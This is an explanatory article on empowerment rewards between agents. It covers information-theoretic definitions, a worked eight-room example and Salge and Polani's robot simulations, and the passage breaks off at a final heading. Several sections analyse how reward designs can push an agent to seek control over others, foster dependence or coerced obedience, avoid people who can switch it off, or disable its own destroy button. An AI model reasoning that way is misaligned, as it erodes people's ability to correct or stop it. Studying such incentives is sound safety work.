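# Rewarding an agent for control over others and rewarding it for increasing others' control

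## What empowerment measures, and three ways to reward it between agents

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could change its own future. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game character, a program or a person. Someone in a locked room has less empowerment than someone in the same room with a key, whatever either wants to do. Researchers first used empowerment to give machines a general-purpose motive, and later applied it to pairs of agents. In a pair, the actor is the agent that receives the reward, and the partner is the agent it affects. The designer can reward the actor for its own influence over what happens to the partner, or for increasing the partner's influence over the partner's own future. These two rewards use nearly the same formula but can lead to opposite behaviour.

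Most of this work takes place in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Normally a designer writes the reward for one task, such as points for landing and a penalty for crashing. An intrinsic reward is not tied to a particular task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses the term for a reward that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not on hidden properties of the environment. Empowerment and curiosity are both intrinsic rewards.

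### From mutual information to empowerment

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For an action *A* and a later state *S*,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where *H(S)* is the uncertainty about the later state before you learn the action, and *H(S | A)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

An agent in the middle cell of a small grid can move up, down, left or right. If it chooses each move with equal probability, an onlooker who did not see the move has four equally likely cells to consider, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning the move removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the move and the agent's resulting cell is 2 bits. If walls surround the agent's starting cell, all four moves leave it where it was and the mutual information is 0. It is also 0 without walls if every move sends the agent to one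 of the four cells at random, because the onlooker then learns nothing about the agent's location from the move.

Mutual information depends on how the agent tends to act as well as on the walls. In the open cell, an agent that goes up half the time, down a quarter of the time, and left and right an eighth of the time each generates 1.75 bits, while an agent that always goes up generates none. Channel capacity doesn't depend on how the agent acts, because it is the largest mutual information that any mix of inputs could produce through a given channel. For the open cell, it is 2 bits.

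In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied channel capacity to the link between an agent's actions and its own later sensor readings. They wanted a utility function that nobody would have to redesign for each creature and task. Sugar matters to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and what these have in common, they argued, is that more of each brings more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players saw the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. But a count of moves is a poor measure in general, since several moves may have the same result and one move may have several. Their definition counts distinguishable effects instead:

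$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\; S_n \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the next *n* actions, and *S*ₙ is the state after them. The number of actions, *n*, is called the horizon. The maximum is over all probability distributions over sequences of *n* actions.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. They illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. On open ground, two steps allow 25 action sequences but only 13 end cells, so two-step empowerment is about 3.7 bits. In a corner, the agent can reach only 6 cells, which gives about 2.6 bits. The horizon matters because a wall two squares away lowers two-step empowerment but doesn't affect one-step empowerment.

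What counts as the "later state" matters just as much. The original definition counts only control that the agent can perceive. Later researchers often use the state of the world itself, or a selected part of it, such as position without speed. Two researchers who select different parts can get different empowerment values for the same agent in the same place.

### What an agent could do and what it does

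The action mix that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, not to predict or plan what the agent will do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff. The agent may prefer a place from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option. But it does not jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom.

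Acting on empowerment therefore takes a separate step. In the usual greedy version, the agent predicts the state that would follow each available action, computes that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest value. If the outcome is uncertain, it averages empowerment over the possible next states. An agent can also look further ahead. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) use empowerment as a reward and let an ordinary learning algorithm find a policy that leads to high-empowerment states.

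*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) introduced the term "effective empowerment" for the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the behaviour that person and machine actually follow, without taking a maximum. Instead of a fixed horizon, effective empowerment uses the current action and a state some random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, and adds up the results over time with a discount. For the same actions, later state and horizon, the mutual information under actual behaviour can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all mixes of actions, including the actual one.

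Effective empowerment is much more practical to estimate, because a program can use recordings of what people do and need not work out what they might do at their best. Myers and colleagues also prefer it on principle, since an assistant then supports the person's actual behaviour rather than every state they could conceivably reach. The drawback is that the measure depends on the person's habits. Someone who always walks straight to the exit has zero effective empowerment at each step, even if every door in the building is open. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues raise a related worry about rewarding actual mutual information between agents' actions. It is high only while the agents keep varying what they do, and once they have found a good way of doing a task, variation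 may be a mistake. Rewarding potential influence avoids this problem.

Neither measure contains a goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with wide influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have over one that would let the person attain all of those goals. Suppose one control panel switches each of ten lamps on or off and another opens either of two doors. The lamps offer 10 bits of empowerment and the doors 1 bit, even if the person only wants to go through a door. Empowerment is a proxy for usefulness only when the states it counts are ones that somebody might want.

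### Three quantities between two agents

With an actor and a partner in the same environment, a designer has to specify whose actions go into the formula and whose later state comes out. The three combinations that matter most are these:

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose later state |
|---|---|---|
| Own empowerment | the actor's | the actor's |
| Influence over the partner | the actor's | the partner's |
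| Partner's empowerment | the partner's | the partner's |

Each is a channel capacity in bits, and each can serve as a reward for the actor. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) used all three at once to control a computer-game character that accompanies the player. Influence over the partner is called "transfer empowerment" in that paper and in most of the technical literature.

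When the actor works to raise the partner's empowerment, the maximum runs over what the partner could do. The actor's own behaviour is part of the partner's environment, like the walls and the doors. The actor chooses that behaviour to give the partner as much control as possible.

An actor's own empowerment and its influence over a partner are easy to confuse because both measure the effects of the actor's actions. They also overlap whenever the actor's later state includes facts about the partner. For example, a robot whose camera shows where a person is standing can increase its own empowerment by becoming able to push that person around. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) avoids much of this overlap in its game by letting each character sense its own rotation and health but not the other's.

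Confusing influence over the partner with the partner's empowerment has worse consequences, since both concern the partner's future and both can pass for "caring about" the partner. A guard who can put a prisoner in any one of four cells has 2 bits of influence over where the prisoner ends up, while the prisoner has none. If the guard unlocks all four cells and goes home, the prisoner has the 2 bits and the guard has none. In the experiments in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), an altruistic agent maximizes another agent's empowerment, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from maximizing the altruist's own ability to influence that agent's state.

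Shah and colleagues also show mathematically how the two quantities can work against each other. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state, and everyone else's actions as noise. The more strongly the actor's actions affect the partner's state, the more noise the actor can add to the partner's channel, and noise lowers the channel's capacity. A stronger effect does not always lower capacity, because an actor whose behaviour the partner can predict adds no noise, and an actor strong enough to push the partner can often also clear obstacles from its path.

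Papers define "transfer empowerment" differently. Salge and Polani measure it from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, while Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton use the opposite direction for their game character. Van der Heiden and colleagues measure it to the other agent's next action instead of its sensors, because they want to capture only influence that passes through the other agent's decisions. A claim about transfer empowerment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction and the endpoint.

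### How researchers compute these quantities

In a small world without chance, a program can list the action sequences and count the distinct end states. Where outcomes are uncertain, the standard exact method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly improves a guess at the best mix of actions. For example, an agent at X might have two actions, "stay" and "jump". "Stay" always leaves it at X, while "jump" takes it to Y half the time and otherwise fails.

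1. Start with an even mix. The average outcome is then X three times in four.
2. For each action, compute how far its outcomes differ from that average. "Stay" scores 0.42 bits and "jump" 0.21.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The mix moves to about 54% "stay" and 46% "jump".
4. Repeat until the mix stops changing. It settles at 60% and 40%, where the mutual information is 0.32 bits, slightly above the 0.31 of the even mix.

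This works only on a small scale. With five actions and a horizon of ten, there are already nearly ten million sequences. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) lists this search over sequences among the obstacles to practical use, along with the difficulty of estimating mutual information when states have many dimensions or horizons are long.

Empowerment can be estimated with less computation by sampling. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated 1,000 random trajectories in a grid world and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In continuous worlds, almost every end state is distinct, so counting them doesn't work, and the paper used their variance instead. Both methods treat the spread of end states as a measure of control, so they mislead when the spread comes from chance. Du and colleagues say the variance measure assumes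 that noise is weak and even.

Larger problems need learned approximations. Belikov describes one in which a neural network predicts an action from the states before and after it. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true action, minus the logarithm of the probability with which the agent chose it. For the open cell with four equally likely moves, a network that always identifies the move with certainty gives 0 − (−2) = 2 bits. In the walled cell, the best the network can do is assign each move a probability of one in four, so the reward is −2 − (−2) = 0. An imperfect network lowers the average reward, so this method tends to underestimate empowerment.

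Text requires a different approach, because a program that counts strings treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) trains networks to distinguish real later observations from random ones, once with knowledge of the action and once without, and takes the difference between the scores. In grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact values are available, its estimates of effective empowerment had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. This is good evidence that the method ranks states roughly correctly, which is most of what a greedy agent needs, but weaker evidence that it gets the number of bits right.

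An actor can compute or estimate any of the three quantities and use it as a reward. Often the choice makes no difference. For example, a robot with a dead battery cannot move itself, push anyone or help anyone, so charging it raises all three rewards. The choice matters when the act that gives the actor the most influence over the partner is not the act that leaves the partner with the most control.

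## A worked example: eight rooms, a gate and a cart

An invented building shows when those two acts differ. It has a hall and eight rooms, four in a west wing and four in an east wing. The partner starts in the hall, and its later state is the room where it ends up, regardless of anything else, such as whether it is comfortable or has company. The numbers in this example come from the definitions, not from an experiment.

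### Five arrangements

If both wings are open and the partner can walk anywhere, it can bring about eight different results, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The actor has no effect on where the partner goes, so the actor's influence is 0.

Now a gate always closes one wing, and the actor decides which. The partner can still choose among four rooms, which gives it 2 bits. The choice of wing gives the actor 1 bit.

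With the cart, the partner cannot walk and the actor can drive the partner to any of the eight rooms, so the actor has 3 bits of control over the partner's location and the partner has none. If someone instead bricks the partner into one room permanently, both have 0 bits, because neither can change the partner's location.

Finally, give the actor a key to room 1. The actor can hold the partner there or release it, and a released partner wanders into one of the eight rooms at random. Two options might seem to be worth 1 bit. But one time in eight the released partner wanders into room 1 anyway, so an onlooker who finds it there can't be sure what the actor did. Information theorists call this a Z-channel: one input always produces the same output, and the other input sometimes produces that output too. If this happens with probability *p*, the capacity is

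$$C = \log_2\!\left(1 + (1-p)\,p^{\,p/(1-p)}\right),$$

which for *p* = 1/8 is about 0.72 bits. The mix of actions that achieves it holds the partner about 55% of the time. The partner's own empowerment depends on what the actor does with the key. It is 3 bits while the door is unlocked, because the partner could pick any room even if it happens to pick at random, and 0 while the door is locked.

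| Arrangement | Actor's influence over the partner | Partner's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Both wings open | 0 | 3 |
| Actor chooses the open wing | 1 | 2 |
| Actor drives the cart | 3 | 0 |
| Partner bricked into one room | 0 | 0 |
| Actor has the key to room 1 | 0.72 | 3 unlocked, 0 locked |

### What the influence reward favours

An actor rewarded for influence would rank the cart highest, then the gate, then the key, with the open building and the bricked-up room tied for last. By this measure, permanent imprisonment is exactly as bad as complete freedom for the partner, because in both cases nothing the actor does makes any difference.

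The key is worth 0.72 bits whether or not the actor turns it, because, as Salge and colleagues stress, empowerment counts only potential effects. So as long as the lock will still work tomorrow, the actor has no reason either to lock the partner in tonight or to let it out. A difference as small as the effort of walking to the door then determines where the partner spends the night. Rewarding the actor's actual influence instead would be worse in one way. The actor would get no reward for leaving the key unused or keeping the door shut. To get the full 0.72 bits, it would have to keep locking the partner in and letting it out, in no predictable order.

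The influence reward also favours a predictable partner. If the released partner always went to room 5, its location would reveal exactly what the actor had done, and the key would be worth 1 bit. Obedience can be worth much more. Suppose both wings are open and the actor can only announce a room number over a loudspeaker. The actor gets 0 bits if the partner ignores the announcements and 3 bits, as many as with the cart, if the partner always obeys. If the partner obeys half the time and otherwise picks a room at random, the actor gets only 0.78 bits, so most of the gain comes from eliminating the remaining disobedience.

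The actor would still have 3 bits if the partner didn't obey but always went to the room after the one announced. Salge and Polani likewise observe that a robot's responses to a person have to be consistent, but that it doesn't matter which response goes with which action. It also doesn't matter how the actor gets this consistency. It could win the partner's trust by announcing truthfully where lunch is, or it could use threats.

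Dependence, where the partner can reach rooms only with the actor's continued help or permission, raises the actor's influence for the same reason. If the partner climbed out of the cart half the time and wandered off at random, the actor's influence would fall from 3 bits to 0.78. The actor could restore it to 3 bits by locking the cart, or by letting the partner's legs weaken until it stopped climbing out.

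Still, this reward sometimes gives the actor a reason to help the partner. If the partner's foot gets stuck in the floor of the hall and nobody can move the partner, the actor's influence is 0 until it frees the partner. An actor with a cart would also gain by building eight more rooms, since sixteen destinations give it 4 bits of influence. An enemy character in a computer game, like the one Guckelsberger and colleagues built, can even have a similar reason to heal the player. But helping raises the actor's reward only if the actor can affect the partner afterwards. Eight new rooms that the partner could reach only by choosing to walk there would add nothing to the reward.

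### The limit on a shared variable

In the open building, with the gate and with the cart, the two numbers add up to 3 bits. That is the most they can add up to when both agents are acting on the same eight-way outcome. Write *A* for the actor's action, *B* for the partner's and *S* for the room. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(A;S) + I(B;S\mid A) = I(A,B;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A,B) \le \log_2 8 = 3.$$

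*I(A;S)* measures how much an onlooker learns about the room from the actor's action, and *I(B;S | A)* measures how much more the partner's action tells an onlooker who already knows the actor's. Their sum can't exceed the uncertainty about the room, which is at most 3 bits.

If the agents choose independently, *I(B;S | A)* is at least as large as *I(B;S)*, so the simpler sum *I(A;S)* + *I(B;S)* can't exceed 3 bits either. The simpler sum can exceed 3 bits if one agent's choice depends on the other's. For example, if the actor points at a room and the partner always goes to it, each agent's action alone reveals the room, so the sum is 6 bits, even though the partner's action adds no information once you know where the actor pointed.

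This makes precise a remark by Salge and Polani, who describe control over a specific shared variable as a limited resource, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. Control can also disappear without going to anyone, as when the partner is behind bricks. Some is also lost with the key. If the actor holds the partner 55% of the time, the actor contributes 0.72 bits and the partner 1.35, for a total of 2.07. The rest is lost because the partner is in room 1 so often.

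*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, treats two agents in one environment as two senders sharing a communication channel, called a multiple-access channel. The inequality above then limits their combined sending rate. Some channels let both agents send at full rate because each affects a separate part of the result. With the gate, for example, the actor determines the wing and the partner determines which of its four rooms, without either interfering with the other's choice.

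In their example of two agents in a corridor, the total depends on how far apart the agents are and which moves they can make. Each agent can step left, step right or stay, and they can't occupy the same tile. If they choose independently, the pair has 3.17 bits of joint control over their positions when they are two tiles apart, 2.92 when they are one tile apart and 2.5 when they are touching. Coordinating their moves raises the touching pair's total to about 2.58 bits. If the agents can't choose to stay, the total is 2 bits at all three distances, even though they still collide. Agents can therefore get in each other's way without reducing their joint control in the information-theoretic sense.

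Once the agents reach the 3-bit limit, the eight rooms are rivalrous options, meaning one agent can gain control over the outcome only if the other loses some. Options are non-rivalrous when both agents can gain, which here requires more possible outcomes. If each wing grows from four rooms to eight, the partner's control rises from 2 bits to 3, and the actor keeps its 1 bit from the gate.

Other agents can also raise an agent's empowerment just by being nearby. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put different numbers of randomly moving agents on a grid and found that average empowerment peaked at a middle density. Agents in a dense crowd could hardly move. Empowerment was also low at low densities, partly because the sensors registered only how crowded an agent's surroundings were, so an agent alone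 could move freely without changing its readings.

### Assumptions about the other agent

In the case with the key, the actor has 0.72 bits of control and the partner has 3 while the door is unlocked. The total of 3.72 bits is more than the 3 bits in the outcome, but it doesn't break the limit because the two numbers rest on incompatible assumptions. The actor's 0.72 bits assume that it sometimes locks the door, and the partner's 3 bits assume that the actor never does. The chain rule applies to what both agents do in the same situation, whereas each empowerment value is a maximum that takes the other agent's behaviour as given.

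An extreme case has two rooms and a switch for each agent. The partner ends up in room 0 if the switches are in the same position and in room 1 if they differ, so *S* = *a* XOR *b*. If each agent assumes that the other will leave its switch alone, each computes that its own switch gives it 1 bit of control, although there is only 1 bit to share. If each assumes that the other flips its switch at random, both compute 0, because an agent's own switch then doesn't change the odds of either room. Assuming that the other agent flips one time in ten gives 0.53 bits.

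So two researchers can correctly report 1 bit and 0 bits for the same agent in the same place if they make different assumptions. The assumption can also change within one method. When Shah and colleagues compute an agent's empowerment, they treat the other agents' actions as noise, but when the agent then picks its next action, it assumes that all the others do nothing. Each of their agents also has its own later state, and one agent's control reduces another's only through the physical coupling between them. The actor and partner in this example instead share one outcome, the room.

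### What the partner's-empowerment reward favours

Rewarding the actor for the partner's empowerment reverses most of the ranking. The open building comes first with 3 bits and the gate second with 2, while the cart and the bricked-up room tie at 0. An actor with this reward would take down the gate and knock through the bricks. It would also build eight more rooms, provided the partner could choose to enter them.

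The contrast is sharper with the key. The influence reward depends on whether the actor has a working key, not on whether the door is locked. The partner's-empowerment reward does depend on whether the door is locked. An actor with this second reward would leave the door open but would have no reason to give up the key, because who has it doesn't affect the reward.

A reward for the partner's empowerment can favour dependence. Suppose the partner can't walk, and the actor drives it to whichever room it names. The partner has 3 bits of empowerment, as many as if it could walk, because the actor's reliable service counts as part of the partner's environment. (The actor's potential influence is also 3 bits, since it could drive somewhere else.) The reward therefore gives the actor no reason to help the partner walk again. If the cart can reach sixteen rooms and the partner can walk to only eight,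 the actor gets a higher reward by putting the partner in the cart, even if the partner loses the ability to walk as a result.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) analyse a related case for a robot rewarded for human power, which they measure by the goals people can reach. A person may be able to pause the robot or destroy it. For most settings of their model, the robot disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help to the person. The robot leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to pause or destroy it, or relies on it too heavily. The cart's driver has the same reason to make dismissal impossible, because a partner that dismisses its only driver drops from 3 bits to 0.

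To reduce dependence, they suggest making the system assume that it may start acting at random, or even against the person. If the driver is expected to go to a random room on one trip in ten, the eight-room cart gives the partner 2.33 bits, less than the 3 bits from walking. But the sixteen-room cart gives 3.18 bits, which is still more than walking. So the remedy works only if the assumed failure is frequent or harmful enough to outweigh what the partner gains by depending on the actor. The risk of the driver turning permanently hostile would count for more, at least over a long horizon.

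As with the lamps and the doors, the reward doesn't depend on what the partner wants. If the partner only ever wants room 5, and the actor can open either that room alone or the other seven, the reward is 0 bits for opening room 5 and 2.81 bits for opening the seven rooms the partner has no use for. In an instance from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, seven irrelevant switches give the person 9 bits over three time steps, because the person can flip one switch or none at each step. Making all four possible goals reachable instead gives only 3.70 bits, because the person can reach any of the four goals at any of three times, or never reach one.

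That instance was deliberately built as a trap, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no such trap could occur. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a measure based on how reliably a person could attain each goal. The two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even in these favourable conditions, empowerment is only a moderately good guide to which state serves a person best.

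Adding rooms can also reduce a partner's power. Heitzig and Potham measure power by taking the probability that a person would reach each possible goal if they tried, squaring it, adding up the squares and taking the logarithm. They also discount for delay and allow exponents other than 2. For a partner that never makes mistakes, the open building gives 3 bits on this measure too. But suppose the partner is easily confused, and is only about 7.4 times as likely to enter the room it wants as any particular other room. Without the discount, it then has 1.02 bits of power with four rooms, 1.08 with eight and 0.80 with sixteen, and its power is highest with about six. Empowerment keeps rising with every added room, because it is calculated as if the partner could make perfect use of them all.

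The actor's choice also depends on its time horizon. Suppose the gate has closed the east wing, and the actor can open it only by taking timbers from the west wing's roof. If it does, the partner immediately goes from 2 bits to 3, but a month later the roof falls in, the damage spreads, and only one usable room is left. With a horizon of a day, the actor takes the timbers. With a horizon of two months, it compares 0 bits with the 2 the partner would keep, and leaves the roof alone. Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation, and give the example of environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to limit damage later. The definition allows a long horizon, but the actor would have to predict the state of the roof, and what the partner could do about it, for the whole two months.

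## A robot near a person: which direction of influence to reward

Salge and Polani discussed the time horizon in a paper about robots that share rooms with people. They wanted to replace the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from a 1942 science fiction story by Isaac Asimov. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, to let a person come to harm. The Second makes it obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third makes it protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Salge and Polani agreed with the sentiment but saw no way to program it. Robots at the time of the paper could barely interpret a word like "harm", and courts still argue about what it covers. They also didn't think a stop button was enough, since the robot may be doing something vital when somebody presses it.

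Robots have since become much better with language. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that puts a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf when asked. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* steers robots with written rules generated from real-world data, and its best result was 84.3% alignment on its own safety benchmark. So the objection to verbal laws is weaker than it was in 2017. But a request to move a watering can doesn't specify where the robot should stand while people walk past. Salge and Polani meant empowerment to fill gaps like this. The robot would use it to choose among ways of doing its main job, or to find something useful to do when it has no job.

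### Three measures on a simulated floor

Salge and Polani replace the Third Law with the robot's own empowerment, because a broken or trapped robot has little of it. They replace the First with the person's empowerment, which the robot tries to keep high, and the Second with the person's potential influence over the robot. The robot is the actor here, so this last measure runs in the opposite direction from the actor's influence over the partner.

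Each measure was tested on a simulated floor with one robot and one person, where each agent's later state was just its own position. A shaded map shows the measure's value for every place the robot might stand.

In one simulation, the robot shuts down whenever it is within a fixed distance of the person, similar to a safe stop that Parada describes in current robots. Inside that circle the robot can't act, so its own empowerment is zero. Its empowerment is also low just outside the circle, because the person might step closer within the next three moves. How low depends on how the robot forecasts the person's movement. Salge and Polani compared two forecasts, using 2,000 random paths. In the more accurate one, the person headed for the upper left, which shifted the area of low empowerment and sharpened its edge. A robot with this forecast could stay closer to the person without losing as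 much empowerment, as long as it kept to the side the person was walking away from.

A robot rewarded only for its own empowerment would therefore avoid the one person who can switch it off. It might approach someone who could repair it, but would otherwise have no particular reason to stay near people. Salge and Polani also describe a physical robot, built by Leu and colleagues in 2013, that followed a person while using its own empowerment to keep clear of walls and narrow passages. The programmers had to add the person-following behaviour separately.

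Rewarding the robot for the person's empowerment gives it a reason to help. In the second simulation, a laser beam bars the person's way but doesn't harm the robot, whose body can block it. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, since the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. The robot doesn't need to know whether the person wants to cross, but it has a reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to cross within the horizon. When the robot is far from both the person and the beam, small changes in its position don't affect the person's empowerment.

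A robot rewarded for its influence over the person would also gain by being near the beam, but the gain would come from being able to step in and out, much as the actor with the key gained from being able to lock the door. It would have no reason to stay in the beam while the person crossed.

In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalled that Asimov's robots may end up putting people into safe containers. Rewarding a robot for the person's empowerment discourages this, because someone in a container can't do much, however safe they are.

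In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) later tested this reward in a more crowded setting, a simulation with five pedestrians. They trained a robot to reach its destination without collisions while keeping the pedestrians' empowerment high. The pedestrians took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their own destinations, the same as when they couldn't see the robot and so never made way for it. With a leading rival method they took 10.7 seconds, because that robot had learned that people would get out of its way. The empowerment robot's own trip took 0.3 seconds longer as a result of its behaviour. Thirty volunteers then each steered a simulated pedestrian across the robot's path, and they rated the empowerment robot's social behaviour above that of the two alternatives. This is better evidence than a shaded map,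 though the volunteers encountered the robot only on a screen.

### Whose position is at stake

The third map keeps the shutdown circle but shows the person's influence over the robot. A bright ring surrounds the person at the shutdown distance. When the robot is on this ring, the person can stop it by stepping toward it or leave it running by stepping away, so the person's movements affect where the robot ends up. The ring lies exactly where the robot's empowerment begins to fall.

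The reward for the robot's own empowerment therefore drives it out of the ring, while the reward for the person's influence over it draws it in. A designer who wants the robot to stay where a person can stop it has to give the second reward enough weight to override the first.

Rewarding the robot for its influence over the person would also keep it nearby, and the game companion built by Guckelsberger and colleagues uses that direction. Salge and Polani usually prefer to reward the person's influence over the robot, partly because control over a shared variable is limited, as with the 3 bits in the eight rooms. In the ring, the shared variable is the robot's position, and the person gains control over it at the robot's expense. If the robot were instead rewarded for influence over the person's position, the person could lose control over their own position. The limit applies in both directions,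 but only rewarding the robot's influence gives it a reason to take control of the person.

That reason doesn't always lead to harm, since the robot may find something to influence that the person never controlled. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) even has a robot limit a person's choices to help them. The robot tends to take the actions that would serve several possible goals, which leaves the person with actions that reveal their goal. If soup and salad both need chopped onions, such a robot would chop the onions, see whether the person reaches for the stock or the lettuce, and then help with that dish. The person loses some options for a while, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the robot uses what it learns.

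Letting people steer the robot can also reduce the robot's own control. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as how far its observations can shape its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, and that it can be in tension with the agent's own empowerment. The robot's environment includes the person, so a designer may be unable to maximize both the robot's responsiveness to people and its control over its own observations.

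### Influence through the other agent's reactions

Salge and Polani's other reason concerns the two ways a person can influence what the robot senses later. The person can change the robot's sensor readings directly through the environment, for example by pushing it or by stepping close enough to shut it down. The person can also do something that the robot notices and responds to, so that the robot's own response changes what it senses next.

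They illustrate this second route with a robot that copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight. The person's influence is then high wherever the robot can see the person and is outside the shutdown circle. This influence is highest at some distance from the person, so a person can control a robot that isn't close by.

The value of this route depends on how reliably the robot responds, just as the loudspeaker's value depended on how reliably the partner obeyed. A robot rewarded for the person's influence can increase that influence by changing how it responds.

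With the reverse reward, the second route goes through the person, so the robot's influence depends on how reliably the person reacts to it. Salge and Polani say that the robot can't optimize the person's reactions and that people shouldn't have to optimize them for the robot's sake. The first claim is too strong. A robot could win or force people's obedience in the same ways as the actor with the loudspeaker, and that possibility strengthens the case against the reverse reward.

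Reliable responses aren't necessarily useful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with the mutual information between a person's goal and the outcome. In 90% of cases, their example interface delivers whichever of two goals the person pursues, which gives 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two outcomes and the person carries on as before, the mutual information is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

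Salge and Polani expect people to learn a robot's responses and use their own movements as simple gestures to direct it. If they do, a swapped interface will inconvenience them only briefly. The argument depends on people being able to learn the responses, which the measure doesn't capture. The measure would also reward a robot for reacting to every step someone takes on the way to the kitchen, whether or not they meant to direct it.

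In the copying simulation, Salge and Polani specified the robot's response in advance. Reliable responses can also emerge from training. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) trained two programs, one that knew the target and sent messages and one that moved. They rewarded getting close to the target and also each program's potential influence over the other's next action. In the hardest task, which had obstacles and a mover that couldn't see the landmarks, the influence reward cut the average distance from the target from 0.52 to 0.44 and more than halved the collision rate. The sender gained almost perfect control over the mover, and one message came to mean "stop". In the simplest task, however, the influence reward nearly doubled the distance, from 0.22 to 0.41. The experiment can't settle which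 direction to reward between a robot and a person, because both programs adapted and the reward covered both directions.

### What the simulations leave out

Salge and Polani present their simulations as proofs of principle. The person in the shutdown and laser cases is simulated too. Salge told Quanta Magazine that they hadn't put the method on a real robot because the channel capacities of a robot and a person are hard to compute far ahead in a complex environment.

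The resulting short horizon limits what the robot can protect, for the same reason that the actor with a one-day horizon took the roof timbers. Salge and Polani therefore consider the method best suited to preventing obstruction and interference that have immediate consequences.

The robot also has to recognize people and model what they can do and perceive. What the model includes in the person's perception determines which abilities the robot protects. If it includes only the person's position, as on the simulated floor, the robot will keep the person mobile but won't protect their sight. If both agents could sense everything, the person's empowerment would equal the person's influence over the robot. Salge and Polani give the agents different sensors to keep the two quantities distinct, partly because they expect a bit of empowerment to be worth more than a bit of influence over the robot.

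A robot that learns its model as it goes may avoid the people it most needs to learn about, because it can't yet predict them and unpredictability lowers empowerment. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots would need something like the socialization that children and young animals go through.

They also leave open how to weigh the three measures against each other. If the person's empowerment always came first, the other two would almost never affect what the robot does, because its options nearly always differ at least slightly in how much they empower the person. In their thought experiment, a robot that strictly follows Asimov's laws would let every robot on Earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. They conjecture that considering the person's empowerment over a long enough horizon would resolve such trade-offs, since people will need working, responsive robots later. But in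 Heitzig and Potham's model, similar reasoning leads a robot to disable its own destroy button. A separate reward for the person's influence over the robot would discourage this, because the person can use the button to affect the robot.

The standard calculation fixes each sequence of actions at the start, so it leaves out anything an agent could achieve by watching the other and adjusting along the way, which is much of what people do when they direct a robot. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, replace the fixed sequences with policies that respond to each new observation. They tested this version on a windy bridge and in a race with an occasional adversary, where the standard calculation tends to underestimate how much control an agent has. They left full multi-agent cases to future work.

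## A computer-game character as the player's helper and as the player's enemy

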